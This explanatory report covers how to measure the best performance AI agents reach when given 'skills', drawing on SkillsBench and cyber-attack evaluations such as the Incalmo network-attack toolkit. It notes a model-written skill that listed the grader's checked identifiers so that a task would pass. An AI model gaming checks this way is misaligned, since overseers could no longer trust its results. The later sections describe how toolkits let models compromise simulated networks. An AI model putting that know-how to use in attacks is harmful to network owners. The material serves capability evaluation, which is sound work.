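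Li and colleagues found a clear violation among the skills that models wrote for themselves. The task was to repair a web page whose layout kept shifting, and the model wrote its skill in the same environment where the checking program graded the work. The skill named the faulty components, listed every identifier the program checked for, and gave the order of repairs. With it, the agent passed a task it had failed with the expert-written skill, which offered only general guidance and measuring tools.

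Other cases are less clear. Li and colleagues studied the tasks where skills helped most and found that some of the skills spelled out the exact file format that the checking program inspected. This is fair if anyone doing the job would need that format, as the rainfall club did for its archive. If only the benchmark's own program needs the format, including it in the skill is partly coaching the agent for the test. A tester can ask whether a line would still help if every name and number in the task changed.

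The chemist read 71 of the tasks before writing anything, and so cannot meet SkillsBench's requirement of independence. The held-out tasks have to protect against copied answers instead, since an answer copied from the development set is useless on a file from a different session. This only works if the tester never lets the chemist see the held-out tasks, even to confirm that the skill covers them.

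### What do experts and public collections add?

Experts contribute knowledge that a model does not apply on its own. On a SkillsBench task about flood risk, agents without skills improvised the statistics. The expert-written skill specified the probability distribution that the US Geological Survey uses for floods and how to call the software that fits it. But the expert may need a technical colleague. Anthropic's *Improving skill-creator* reports that most skill authors are subject experts rather than engineers, and that they lack the means to tell whether a skill loads when it should or whether an edit improved it.

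Public collections may contain a method that nobody on the team would have thought of, and they show what an actor with no expertise could download. If the actor is a lone amateur who can't judge or improve a skill, the tester may only need to select from public skills. For a more capable actor, the tester should both select public skills and write new ones, because that actor can also download a public skill and then improve it.

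Public skills vary in quality. Li and colleagues rated them for completeness, clarity, specificity and examples, and the average score was 6.2 out of 12. For the benchmark, they chose skills from the top quarter, which scored at least 9. A tester can use a similar filter to shorten the list, but these criteria assess only the writing, so a well-written skill that teaches the wrong method would still pass.

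*A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (Shaposhnikov, Gorinova and colleagues, 2026), from the skills company Tessl, used a more elaborate filter. The team started with popular skills by about 100 well-known organisations. They kept those with permissive licences, then removed malformed files, duplicates and anything that failed a security scan. They also dropped skills that needed, for example, a database, a running local service or an existing code repository, because their automatic system could not reliably supply these. About 500 skills remained.

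Those rules make sense for a dataset that the company wanted to publish and run automatically, but a tester imitating a criminal should not adopt all of them. A criminal will ignore the licence and can set up a database in an afternoon. Excluding a strong skill for convenience may lower the best result the tester measures without changing the best result a criminal could get. The security scan is still useful because a malicious skill could damage the tester's systems, but the tester can run a suspicious skill on an isolated machine instead of discarding it.

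### Testing combinations and freezing the best

Ten candidate skills can form 1,024 different sets, counting the empty one, so a tester can rarely try them all. A practical approach is to test each skill alone, then add others to the best one, keeping only those that help. Larger sets are not always stronger. In SkillsBench, agents gained less on average from skills on tasks with four or more skills than on tasks with one to three, although the tasks also differed. Li and colleagues suspect that the extra material creates overhead or gives conflicting guidance.

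Each attempt should start with a clean context, so that nothing carries over from the previous one. Where the quality of the output is a matter of judgement, Anthropic provides comparison agents that judge two results without knowing which skill produced which. The spectrometer tasks have numerical answers and don't need this. The tester gets these results on the development set:

| Skill set | Passes out of 71 |
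|---|---|
| No skill | 18 |
| Public spectroscopy skill | 21 |
| Public skill with a rewritten description | 33 |
| Chemist's skill without the checking script | 50 |
| Chemist's skill with the checking script | 55 |
| Chemist's skill with the script, plus the public skill | 52 |

The second row would have been misleading by itself. The transcripts show that the agent opened the public skill in only nine attempts, because the skill's description mentioned laboratory reports but not raw instrument files. With a better description, the agent opened the skill in most attempts and passed 12 more tasks.

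The difference between 55 and 52 could easily be chance, but the tester has no reason to prefer the larger set, so they choose the chemist's skill with its script. The tester then freezes the configuration, including the skill files, harness, prompts, model version and token budget. After this, they may change it only to fix spurious failures. Any better idea the chemist has later has to wait for another round with new held-out tasks.

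### The held-out test

The agent now attempts the held-out tasks both with and without the frozen skill. SkillsBench runs its own comparison this way. Each attempt gets a fresh copy of the same environment, and only the skills differ, so the gain is

gain = pass rate with skills − pass rate without skills

The spectrometer agent attempts each of the 25 tasks four times with the skill and four times without it. It passes 76 of 100 attempts with the skill and 26 of 100 without it, a gain of 50 percentage points. The tester estimates the ceiling from the 76% pass rate. The 26% pass rate is close to the development baseline of 25%, which suggests that the two sets of tasks are about equally hard.

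With the skill, the agent passed 77% of the development tasks, almost the same as on the held-out ones. A much higher development score would have suggested that the chemist had fitted the instructions to those files. For such cases, METR advised also testing a less closely fitted agent to see whether overfitting had reduced the final score.

The 76 is less precise than it looks. If the four attempts at each task were independent, its standard error would be about 4 points. If all four always had the same outcome, the tester would have only 25 independent results, and the standard error would be about 9 points.

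Thirteen of the 24 failures with the skill involved mixtures of dyes. A tester who had classed those as spurious would report 89%. If the chemist had blamed the missed dark readings on weak reasoning and written nothing about them in the skill, most of the 50-point gain would have disappeared, and the agent would have looked much less capable. METR asked evaluators to declare that they knew of no easy way to improve the result dramatically, and ideally to have another team try. A second chemist who found a rule for identifying the dyes would show that 76% was too low.

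### Why keep the rejected skills?

NAAIMES asks evaluators to record which settings they tried, which they discarded, and why they chose the final configuration. UK AISI has its researchers share negative results so that colleagues do not repeat the work. Such a record matters even more when a tester wants to treat the score as a ceiling, because it shows others how many attempts the team made and how varied they were.

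The tester should record why each skill was rejected, along with its score. "Public skill, 21 of 71" suggests a poor method, while "the agent opened it in nine attempts" suggests a poor description that can be fixed in a minute. The tester should also keep the rejected files and run them again with later models, because a later model may easily follow a long procedure that the current one can't.

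## How much do expert-written skills raise scores?

The 50-point gain in the spectrometer example is invented. The broadest real measurements come from SkillsBench, where expert-written skills raised the average pass rate by 16.6 points. On one task, the pass rate rose from 2% to 94%, but on 13 of the 87 tasks, agents did worse with skills than without them.

### The paired runs

Li and colleagues selected the 87 tasks from 400 submissions. The tasks resemble paid work, such as comparing hedge funds' quarterly filings or scheduling a factory around maintenance. Eighty-one of them are estimated to take a human specialist more than an hour without AI. A fixed program checks every result.

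The team tested 15 models in OpenHands, an open-source harness. Three of them also ran in their developers' own harnesses (Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI), which makes 18 combinations of model and harness. Each combination attempted every task three times with skills and three times without, for 9,396 attempts in total. All 18 scored higher with skills, but the gains varied widely. The table shows six of the combinations.

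| Model and harness | Gain in points | Without skills | With skills | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.1 in OpenHands | 25.7 | 32.7% | 58.4% | 38.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | 24.8 | 36.0% | 60.8% | 38.7% |
| GPT-5.5 in OpenHands | 15.8 | 51.5% | 67.3% | 32.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenHands | 8.4 | 45.7% | 54.1% | 15.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash in OpenHands | 7.1 | 41.1% | 48.2% | 12.1% |
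| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite in OpenHands | 4.1 | 16.0% | 20.1% | 4.9% |
| Average of all 18 | 16.6 | 33.9% | 50.5% | 25.5% |

Because the gains differ so much, a tester can't estimate a model's score with skills by adding 16.6 points to its score without them. The ranking can also change. Claude Opus 4.8 was 13 points ahead of GLM 5.1 without skills and about 4 points behind it with them.

The last column shows how much of the remaining room for improvement the skills closed:

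normalised gain = (pass rate with skills − pass rate without) / (100 − pass rate without)

For GPT-5.5 in OpenHands, the normalised gain is (67.3 − 51.5) / (100 − 51.5) = 15.8 / 48.5, or 32.6%. GPT-5.5 gained slightly fewer points than the average combination but closed more of the distance to a perfect score. The measure can be misleading near the top of the scale. Li and colleagues noted in their first edition that a model going from 90% to 95% has the same normalised gain as one going from 10% to 55%.

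Newer models still benefit from expert-written skills. Vals AI, a company that tests models, ran Li and colleagues' benchmark on later models and updated its results in November 2026. The ten gains it lists range from 17.6 to 25.4 points, and the best score with skills was 69.8%, from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Vals AI also tested GPT-5.5 in OpenHands and got 62.2% with skills, five points lower than Li and colleagues got with the same model and harness. A difference of a few points between two agents' scores is therefore weak evidence that one agent is better.

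Unless noted otherwise, the SkillsBench results in this section come from the latest version. The first edition, from February 2026, had a different set of tasks, 11 domains and seven combinations of older models and harnesses. Its average gain of 16.2 points was similar, but its domain figures are not comparable. For example, Li and colleagues reported a gain of 51.9 points in healthcare, which is no longer a domain. Evaluating Evals' *SkillsBench Review* points out that this figure came from only two tasks, both of which the latest version lists under natural science. The public leaderboard's scores also differ, because BenchFlow's *SkillsBench v1.1* counts only attempts that did not time out.

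### Which tasks gain the most?

| Domain | Gain in points | Without skills | With skills | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | 28.8 | 42.0% | 70.8% | 14 |
| Media and content production | 24.1 | 23.3% | 47.4% | 5 |
| Cybersecurity | 18.9 | 29.5% | 48.4% | 7 |
| Industrial and physical systems | 15.7 | 23.9% | 39.6% | 14 |
| Finance and economics | 14.2 | 19.1% | 33.3% | 9 |
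| Office work | 12.6 | 40.5% | 53.0% | 14 |
| Software engineering | 11.6 | 37.6% | 49.2% | 16 |
| Mathematics and operations research | 9.7 | 45.7% | 55.4% | 8 |

Li and colleagues suggest that skills help most where the model's training included little of the relevant procedure. This is plausible, since training data contains far more programming than seismology, but a few tasks can determine a domain's average. In cybersecurity, skills raised the pass rate from 0% to 81.5% on a task about detecting intrusions and from 1.9% to 61.1% on one about auditing software dependencies. Those two tasks account for all of the domain's gain, and the average pass rate on the other five fell slightly with skills. Most of the seven tasks are also defensive, such as fixing known flaws, so they are poor evidence of how much skills would help an attacker.

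Gains across the whole benchmark are also concentrated. Ten tasks, which gained 67 points on average, produced nearly half of the total improvement. The skills for these tasks tended to supply something specific that the agent would otherwise have had to guess, such as a script with well-chosen settings or the quirks of an official data source. On the flood-risk task, where the skill named the correct probability distribution, the pass rate rose from 1.9% to 68.5%.

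The average gain would probably be smaller on ordinary work, for several reasons. The maintainers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, so the benchmark is weighted towards tasks where skills matter. The skills also come from the top quarter for quality. Some fit their tasks very closely, despite the checks for leaked answers. Evaluating Evals found that the skill for the hedge-fund task had a script for comparing the second and third quarters of 2025, the same quarters used in the task. The task's author had also added the skill in every case the paper's reviewers examined. Evaluating Evals concludes that the first edition's average may be an upper bound on the benefit in practice.

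A skill that closely fits one task can be a fair way to estimate the most an agent could achieve, because an outsider with one goal can also write a skill for exactly that goal. But the outsider has to work out the right procedure without having seen the solution, while the author of a benchmark task has usually seen it.

The benchmark also lacks a control condition with irrelevant text of the same length. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gain might come from the extra text rather than the procedure in it. Extra text alone seems unlikely to explain the largest gains, such as a rise from 0 to 81.5%.

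### Harness, number and length

Without skills, Claude Opus 4.7 did about equally well in Claude Code (43.0%) and OpenHands (42.1%). With the same skills in both, it scored 61.2% in Claude Code and 53.1% in OpenHands. The gap between harnesses also grew for Gemini 3.1 Pro, from two points without skills to eight with them. A tester who chose a harness by comparing scores without skills could easily have picked the weaker one for a best-case test.

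Gemini's difference is probably due to how often it opened a skill, which was in 90% of attempts in Gemini CLI but only 54% in OpenHands. When it opened one in OpenHands, it passed 69% of the time, though it may have opened skills more often on easier tasks. This explanation doesn't work for Claude, which opened skills slightly less often in Claude Code than in OpenHands. Testers with enough resources should try their skills in more than one harness.

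Agents gained 18.0 points on tasks with one skill, 19.0 on tasks with two or three, and 10.1 on tasks with four or more. When tasks were grouped by the length of their instructions, the gain was 19.0 points in the group with the shortest instructions, 21.5 in the next group, 14.5 in the third, and 0.7 on the five tasks with the longest. These comparisons are between different tasks, so they don't prove that cutting a long skill would improve it, because tasks that need long instructions may be harder to help with.

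In a later experiment, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*, took 41 SkillsBench tasks with at least three skills each and changed only the instructions for combining the skills. GPT-5.5 in Codex passed 52.0% of attempts when told simply to use the skills, and 58.5% when given a plan that specified which files each step should pass to the next. The same kind of plan raised the pass rate of DeepSeek V4 Flash from 39.8% to 51.2% and that of the much smaller Qwen3.5-27B from 21.1% to 27.6%.

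On a task that involved extracting dates and totals from photographed receipts and putting them in a spreadsheet, GPT-5.5 failed all three attempts without the detailed plan and passed all three with it. Following the plan, the model saved the recognised text and the extracted fields as separate files, which in one attempt let it go back to the text, correct the fields and rebuild the spreadsheet. Some of the weakness of large skill sets may therefore come from poor coordination, which a tester can fix. However, the researchers wrote each plan by hand for a particular task. For held-out tasks, a tester would have to write a plan that fits the whole class of tasks.

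### Can a model write its own skills?

Li and colleagues also tested whether a model could write the skills instead of an expert. One session of the model inspected the task and wrote skills for it, under instructions not to solve it. A fresh session then attempted the task with those skills. Scores were lower than with no skills, by 8.1 points for Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, 11.3 for GPT-5.5 in Codex and 11.5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI. Expert-written skills had raised scores for the same three combinations by 18.2 to 24.8 points.

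A small audit of transcripts found several causes. In Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent never opened the new skills in ten of the twelve attempts examined. In Claude Code, the agent had to write the skills and solve the task in the same attempt, and writing sometimes used up the attempt before the agent could solve the task. On a task about converting a 3D model, the agent made a correct file during the writing session but left it in a temporary folder because it was not supposed to solve the task in that session. The attempt ended before the agent produced anything in the solving session.

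When agents did use the skills, mistakes in them could badly hurt the results, as with the wrong unit in the 3D-scan task. Another self-written skill, for measuring vital signs by radar, left out a cross-check that the expert's version had. It also set limits on plausible values that were too loose to exclude its own bad output.

The audit does not fully explain the drop. An unopened skill can't mislead an agent, so it is unclear why Codex lost 11 points. The auditors also picked attempts with extreme results, which may not be typical.

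Self-written skills had little effect in other tests. In the first edition of SkillsBench, where the model wrote down its own advice before starting, the average score fell by 1.3 points. *Knowledge or Calculator?* (Bek, Bok and Sun, 2026), a study of investment tasks, found an average gain of 0.5 points, and a smaller follow-up without a limit on document length found a gain of 3.9. In all these experiments, the model wrote its skills in one go and could not revise them after seeing a score. The results are good evidence against relying on a model's first draft, but they don't cover methods that test and improve a skill over many rounds.

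### What separates good skills from weak ones?

A threat actor with no expertise will probably download a skill rather than write one. To estimate how well that works, Cheng and colleagues gathered 124,425 listings from two public marketplaces and filtered them down to 37,596 skills. For each of the 23 SkillsBench tasks that come with a single skill, they had a model rank the public alternatives by relevance and tested the top five.

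| Agent | No skill | Most relevant public skill | SkillsBench's own skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 36.2% | 42.0% | 49.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash in OpenClaw | 29.0% | 40.6% | 44.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B in OpenCode | 17.4% | 14.5% | 18.8% |

For the two stronger agents, the most relevant public skill gave a useful part of the benefit that the benchmark's own skill gave. These agents had explicit instructions to use the skill, so the table doesn't measure the difficulty of finding it. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) found that gains shrink substantially when agents have to search large collections of general-purpose skills. Rewriting a retrieved skill to suit the task recovered much of the loss, but only if the skill was already reasonably relevant.

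Relevance is an unreliable guide to which skill works best. In 16 of the 69 task-agent pairs that Cheng and colleagues studied, a skill ranked lower for relevance beat the top-ranked one. One task was to clean up medical laboratory results in mixed units. The top-ranked skill could convert units only if the agent knew which unit each number was in, which the data did not specify. The second-ranked skill had reference ranges that help identify wrong units, along with a procedure for dropping incomplete records.

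The researchers then scored the same skills in a different way. They used a model to break each task into basic operations and judge how well a skill supported each one: 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support, 0 for none, and −1 if the skill conflicted with the task's requirements. The skill's score is the average across operations. If a task has eight operations and a skill fully supports four, partly supports two, doesn't support one and conflicts with one, its score is (4 + 1 + 0 − 1) / 8 = 0.5.

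Choosing the skill with the highest score instead of the most relevant one raised the pass rate by 4.3 percentage points for two agents and 5.8 for the third, or three to four more passes in 69 attempts. The researchers devised the method after looking at the same tasks. The method is a promising way to shorten a list of skills with little effort, but a tester should still run the best few candidates.

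Cheng and colleagues also drew 17 recommendations for skill authors from their comparison of transcripts. For example, a skill should define where it does not apply, include every script it mentions, and explain when to stop retrying and change methods. It should also tell the agent to recheck the finished product after any change that could have invalidated an earlier check. The researchers did not test these recommendations individually, so some may matter much more than others.

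Much of this advice is meant to keep the agent on course rather than teach it facts. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern when classifying how skills affected agents. The skill gave the agent a stable procedure to follow in 65.7% of cases and mainly supplied missing knowledge in only 4.5%. A tester who asks an expert only for facts the model lacks may therefore miss most of what a skill can do.

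### Written guidance or working code?

SkillsBench measures the combined effect of a skill's instructions and scripts. Bek and colleagues separated the two by giving agents investment tasks with written documents only, calculation tools only, both, or neither. Their scores allow partial credit and appear here on a scale from 0 to 100, averaged across eight models.

| Task | Neither | Documents only | Tools only | Both |
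|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 kinds of task | 36.6 | 42.2 | 56.1 | 52.8 |
| Naming a portfolio's main risks | 2.3 | 38.2 | 2.9 | 33.2 |
| Estimating losses in a market shock | 1.7 | 8.6 | 46.9 | 28.1 |
| Choosing the best portfolio within set limits | 14.8 | 17.6 | 62.9 | 50.5 |

Documents alone raised scores by 5.6 points and tools alone by 19.5, but the two together raised them by only 16.2. Tools helped most when the answer depended on exact calculation. Models could describe the right computation but made errors when copying hundreds of numbers from one step to the next, which a tested script avoids.

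Agents given both documents and tools probably did worse than agents given only tools because each agent had only 12 turns, and reading the documents used some of them. The agents with both also had to run the tools through a separate script launcher, which may have hurt their performance too. With more turns, the combination might have done better than the tools alone, so this study does not show that documents make tools less effective.

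The documents' large effect on naming risks comes mostly from how the task was scored. The checking program accepted only four exact labels, which the document listed. Bek and colleagues later corrected this and two other scoring problems for the six models that had run without serious failures. The full package's gain on that task then fell from 37.6 points to 7.9, while its gain across all tasks fell only from 21.8 to 19.2.

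A scheduling problem also made GPT-5.4 look weaker than it was by causing false timeouts in 61% of its script runs. Correcting for this and the scoring problems raised its score with skills from 52 to 68. A tester who took the original score as the model's best would have underestimated it by 16 points, even with good skills installed.

### When skills hurt

Skills lowered scores on 13 SkillsBench tasks, but by at most 7.4 points when averaged over all 18 combinations. The largest loss amounts to four fewer passes in 54 attempts, so some of the losses may be chance. Li and colleagues compared transcripts and found plausible causes for others. Some skills prescribed an elaborate method where a quick one would have worked, some replaced a better approach the agent would have used on its own, and some relied on software the agent could not debug.

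The effect on a single agent can be much larger. Cheng and colleagues describe an exam-scheduling task that DeepSeek V4 Flash in Codex passed in all three attempts without skills, but timed out on in all three with them. The skills favoured an exact optimisation method, and in one attempt the agent spent its time debugging it. One of the successful attempts without skills used a simpler search that improves a rough schedule step by step. GPT-5.5, also in Codex, passed all three attempts with the same skills. Its solver failed in one of them too, but the model switched to a simpler method.

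On 32 of the 87 tasks, the same skills helped some of the nine model-harness combinations and hurt others. With only three attempts per condition, one lucky pass raises a task's score by 33 points, so chance must account for some of those 32 tasks. *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (2026) points out that a failed attempt with a skill doesn't show that the skill caused the failure, because the agent might have failed without it. It also cites a benchmark of programming skills in which some skills increased token use by up to 451%. An agent using such a skill could reach a fixed token limit before it finishes.

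Skills for other tasks can also hurt an agent's performance. *Not All Skills Help* (2026) describes an agent that had to buy an item of a certain size on Amazon. A rule about checking playback on Spotify distracted it from the size requirement, and it succeeded once the researchers hid that rule and one other. They estimated each skill's effect by hiding skills at random over many tasks and comparing the results.

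A threat actor can simply leave out a skill that does harm, so a best-case estimate should include attempts without skills. Suppose a tester gets these pass rates on three tasks:

| Task | Without skills | With skills | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| B | 20% | 70% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| Average | 40% | 56.7% | 63.3% |

Installing the skills everywhere gives 56.7%, while using them only on B and C gives 63.3%. The tester must make this choice on development data, because choosing the better result after the final test counts good luck as ability. If a skill has no effect and an agent passes half its attempts either way, the better of the two observed pass rates will average about 66% with three attempts in each condition. On average, the tester would report a gain of 16 points from a useless skill, about as much as SkillsBench found for good ones.

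Held-out tasks are new, so the tester can't reuse a choice made for task A. They need a rule they can apply before seeing any results, such as "leave the skill out when the task allows an approximate answer". They then freeze the rule and the skills, and report the pass rate on the held-out tasks. That rate may be lower than 63.3% if the rule works less well on new tasks than on the old ones.

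## What have specially built tools and guides shown in cyber tests?

SkillsBench's cybersecurity tasks are mostly defensive, but two other projects have tested agents on attacks, with results that seem to disagree. Models that failed almost completely at breaking into simulated networks succeeded on most of them when given a toolkit called Incalmo. On a set of security puzzles, giving an agent about 60 times as much written guidance raised its pass rate by only 8.9 points, which could easily be chance.

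### A toolkit that carries out the model's plans

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built Incalmo to see whether a language model could attack a whole network rather than a single machine. Such an attack can take dozens of steps, and a mistake at one machine can cut the agent off from everything behind it. *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) divides the work between the model and conventional programs that contain no language model. The model only plans, choosing from five broad tasks such as surveying a network or copying data out of it, and the programs turn each task into working commands. Two other services record what the agent has found and work out which routes through the network are open. The model can query them, so it doesn't have to keep every detail in its context.

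Anthropic's summary of the early results covers six models and ten simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines, including one based on the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax. With the toolkit, the models fully compromised five networks and partly compromised four. Without it, no model completed an attack, and only Claude Sonnet 3.5 extracted any data, a single file from one network. A network is included in these counts if at least one of the six models compromised it.

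Singer and colleagues later expanded the benchmark to 40 networks and gave Claude Sonnet 4 five attempts at each, with up to 75 minutes per attempt. They compared Incalmo with the best existing system they had found, an ordinary command line with an expert-written prompt.

| Result, out of 40 networks | With Incalmo | Command line and expert prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Reached at least one target in at least one attempt | 37 | 3 |
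| Reached at least one target in all five attempts | 28 | 0 |
| Reached at least half the targets over five attempts | 21 | 0 |
| Reached every target over five attempts | 9 | 0 |

The comparison was reasonably fair because a specialist at a leading AI company had helped write the prompt, giving the command-line agent some expert guidance. But the agent lacked a set of skills refined over many development tasks, so the result doesn't show that written guidance in general is useless here. Successful attacks with Incalmo took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most $15, which even a lone amateur could afford once somebody else had written the toolkit.

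### Which parts of the toolkit mattered?

Singer and colleagues investigated why agents failed without Incalmo by comparing the agents' logs with reference solutions they wrote for each of the ten original networks. Depending on the model and network, 47–90% of the command-line agent's commands were irrelevant to reaching the target. When it attempted a relevant task, it got the commands wrong 6–41% of the time. Its context also filled with raw output. In one attempt, 108 commands produced 54,000 tokens of text, much of it file paths.

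The researchers then removed parts of the toolkit one at a time (an ablation). Without the five broad tasks, the models had to choose from the 19 narrower actions that the toolkit's own programs use, though they could still query both services. None of the ten models succeeded on any of the ten networks. They had working actions but could not combine them into an attack, so the broad tasks had provided more than correct syntax.

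Hiding the two services from the model had a smaller effect. Each model succeeded on one to five fewer networks, but the toolkit's programs could still use the services.

In a smaller test on three networks, the researchers replaced the conventional programs with agents run by Claude Sonnet 3.5. The system failed on every network when all five programs were replaced, but it sometimes succeeded when only one was. For one of the five tasks, it succeeded on all three networks with that task's program replaced. Each replacement agent had only ten interactions per task, so allowing more might have produced better results.

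The choice of planning model made less difference than the toolkit. With the full toolkit, each of the ten models succeeded on six to nine of the ten networks. Small models with Incalmo did better than large models without it on nine of the networks. The comparison omits some strong models of the time because OpenAI's safeguards stopped its reasoning models from carrying out the attacks.

Anthropic cautions that the researchers built some of Incalmo's tools with these scenarios in mind, and that attacking real networks would require new tools. The ten original networks were therefore partly a development set, in the terms of the spectrometer example. The larger benchmark partly answers this concern, since a program generated the layouts of 30 of its 40 networks. But the same team chose the security flaws, so the 37 successes are better evidence that the toolkit works on new layouts than that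 it works on new kinds of flaw. All the flaws were already publicly known, and nobody was defending the networks.

Even so, 37 may underestimate what the model could do on this benchmark. The three failures were on networks that an attacker has to survey from both outside and inside, and Singer and colleagues think a better route-finding service would fix these failures. In other attempts, the model stopped after reaching one target when the service could have shown it more.

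### Did the toolkit predict what later models would do alone?

By September 2025, Anthropic thought its models had improved enough to attempt the networks without Incalmo. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes tests on nine networks from the same project, in which the models used a command line and standard security tools. On five of the networks, neither Sonnet 4.5 nor any earlier model reached any target.

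In a follow-up, Anthropic compared three setups on the simulation of the Equifax breach.

| Setup | Result |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 with a command line | Gave up without finding the target machines |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 with Incalmo | Took data from all 48 databases |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a command line | Succeeded in 2 of 5 attempts, taking data from at least two databases |

Anthropic concludes that the older model could plan the attack but lacked the technical knowledge and persistence to carry it out. The newer model recognised a well-known flaw and wrote working code to exploit it without help. The security expert Bruce Schneier discussed the result in *AIs Are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) and wrote that models were improving at this faster than he had expected.

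With the Incalmo toolkit, earlier models had therefore done one thing that Sonnet 4.5 later did alone, but Sonnet 4.5 did it less reliably and took much less data. It also made no meaningful progress on five of the nine networks. A forecast for the next model based on the Incalmo result would have been too high.

Later models have closed more of the gap. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 in CAI, a general security harness, on eight networks from Incalmo's benchmark platform. Given an hour per network, the agent captured 67 of 164 targets (41%), including every target on the small and medium networks. An earlier version of CAI with Claude Sonnet 4 had failed in tests by Singer and colleagues. The model probably accounts for much of the improvement, but the harness had changed too, and at least one of the newer test networks had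 only six machines.

Other tests have had similar results. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that Opus 4.5 was the first Claude model to solve one of its separate network challenges unassisted, and in 2026 that Sonnet 4.6 had solved all five. The Decoder reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview could attack corporate networks autonomously in UK AISI's tests.

Together, these results suggest that the toolkit showed roughly a year in advance what models would begin to do without it, but this evidence comes from only one toolkit. Singer and colleagues also warned that developers might train later models on the published benchmark, which would exaggerate the models' improvement.

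The ablations were probably more useful for forecasting than the overall score, because they showed that execution was the main obstacle, and Sonnet 4.5 improved at execution. A tester with a similar result could check each new model for the missing ability instead of waiting for one to complete a whole attack.

Singer and colleagues published Incalmo's code, so outsiders can already use the toolkit. Whether later models will need it therefore matters less for estimating a ceiling. Anthropic treated the failures on five networks as a sign of a critical gap that significantly reduced the risk of catastrophic harm. This is reasonable for a model with standard tools, but older models with Incalmo had at least partly succeeded on nine of the ten original networks. A tester who wants a ceiling should run each new model both with and without the toolkit.

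A score on an undefended network may be much higher than an attacker would achieve against a well-defended one. When Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues added AI agents that monitored and repaired the test networks during the attack, the attacker's success rate fell from 100% to zero on two networks, one with six machines and one with 30.

### What did 180 runs show about written guidance?

The evidence on written guidance comes from an agent that was already good at its tasks. *STRIATUM-CTF* (Hugglestone, Chacko and colleagues, 2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 security tools that reject badly formed requests and return structured results. The agent attempted 15 capture-the-flag puzzles, each of which required it to recover a hidden piece of text. It tried each puzzle three times with each of four amounts of guidance, for 180 runs of up to an hour each. *When Skills Don't Help* (Chacko, Islam and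 colleagues, May 2026) reanalysed these runs as a test of skills.

| Guidance | Tokens | Pass rate on all 15 puzzles | Pass rate on the six hardest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool definitions only | 591 | 77.8% (35 of 45) | 44.4% |
| Lessons from earlier sessions | 12,865 | 82.2% (37 of 45) | 55.6% |
| Structured methods for each type of puzzle | 17,253 | 84.4% (38 of 45) | 61.1% |
| All of the above, with an index and instructions for use | 36,001 | 86.7% (39 of 45) | 66.7% |

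The pass rate rises with every step, but the differences are too small to rule out chance. For the gap of 8.9 points between the first and last rows, the standard error is

√(0.778 × 0.222 / 45 + 0.867 × 0.133 / 45) ≈ 0.080

or 8.0 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of 8.9, from −6.8 to +24.6. The true effect could plausibly be slightly harmful, zero or very large. SkillsBench's average gain of 16.6 points is well inside the interval, so the study can't even show that skills help less here than they do elsewhere.

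If the true effect were 8.9 points, a study of this size would find a statistically significant difference only about one time in five. Raising that to four times in five would take roughly 285 attempts per condition instead of 45, assuming the attempts are independent.

Hugglestone and colleagues report that they found no evidence of a difference, but they don't claim this proves the conditions are equivalent. In their survey, Badhe and colleagues cite the reanalysis as "proving" that skills matter less when an environment gives rich feedback. They also say it covered more than 120 tasks, but it covered 15.

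The agent solved nine of the 15 puzzles every time under every condition, so those nine could not show any benefit. On the other six, the gap widens to 22.2 points, but the interval is also wider, from about −9 to +54, because there were only 18 attempts per condition.

Three of the four extra passes with full guidance came from a single puzzle, which the agent failed in all nine attempts with less guidance and solved in all three with the full set. If guidance made no difference and three of the 12 attempts succeeded regardless, all three would be full-guidance attempts only once in 220 times. This figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the puzzle was singled out after seeing the results for all the puzzles. A tester who wants to find the most the agent can do should still rerun it many times, because an attacker with that kind of problem would choose the full guidance.

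On another puzzle, the agent passed all three attempts with the least guidance and one of three with the most. Taking the best condition for each puzzle would give 42 passes in 45 attempts, or 93%. With three attempts per condition, much of that increase could be luck, for the reason given in the discussion of harmful skills.

The study also differs from a normal test of skills because the agent received all the guidance at the start, whether or not the puzzle needed it. Some runs failed because a tool accepted a request and never replied, which written advice about solving puzzles would not have prevented.

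Research by RAND, a policy research organisation, shows that a null result about what novices can do with AI can go out of date within a year. In an earlier study, people attempting hacking challenges with the help of 2025 models did not do significantly better than people without that help. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues later gave the same challenges to Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, and the models solved each one in under an hour (*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, 2026). These models were newer and also did more of the work, so it is unclear how much each change contributed.

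### Can feedback replace guidance?

Chacko and colleagues hypothesize that the gain was small because skills help less when the environment gives the agent plenty of reliable feedback. They mean that the same action always produces the same result, and that results are structured and arrive soon enough for the agent to change course. For example, if a tool immediately rejects a wrong setting and returns an error that identifies the mistake, the agent can correct it without a guide.

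Other researchers could test the hypothesis. If it is right, skills should help more when raw text replaces the structured results. Within one environment, skills should help less on tasks with frequent, immediate checks than on tasks checked only at the end. Guidance should do harm when it contradicts the feedback and help when it covers things the environment can't reveal, such as a profession's conventions.

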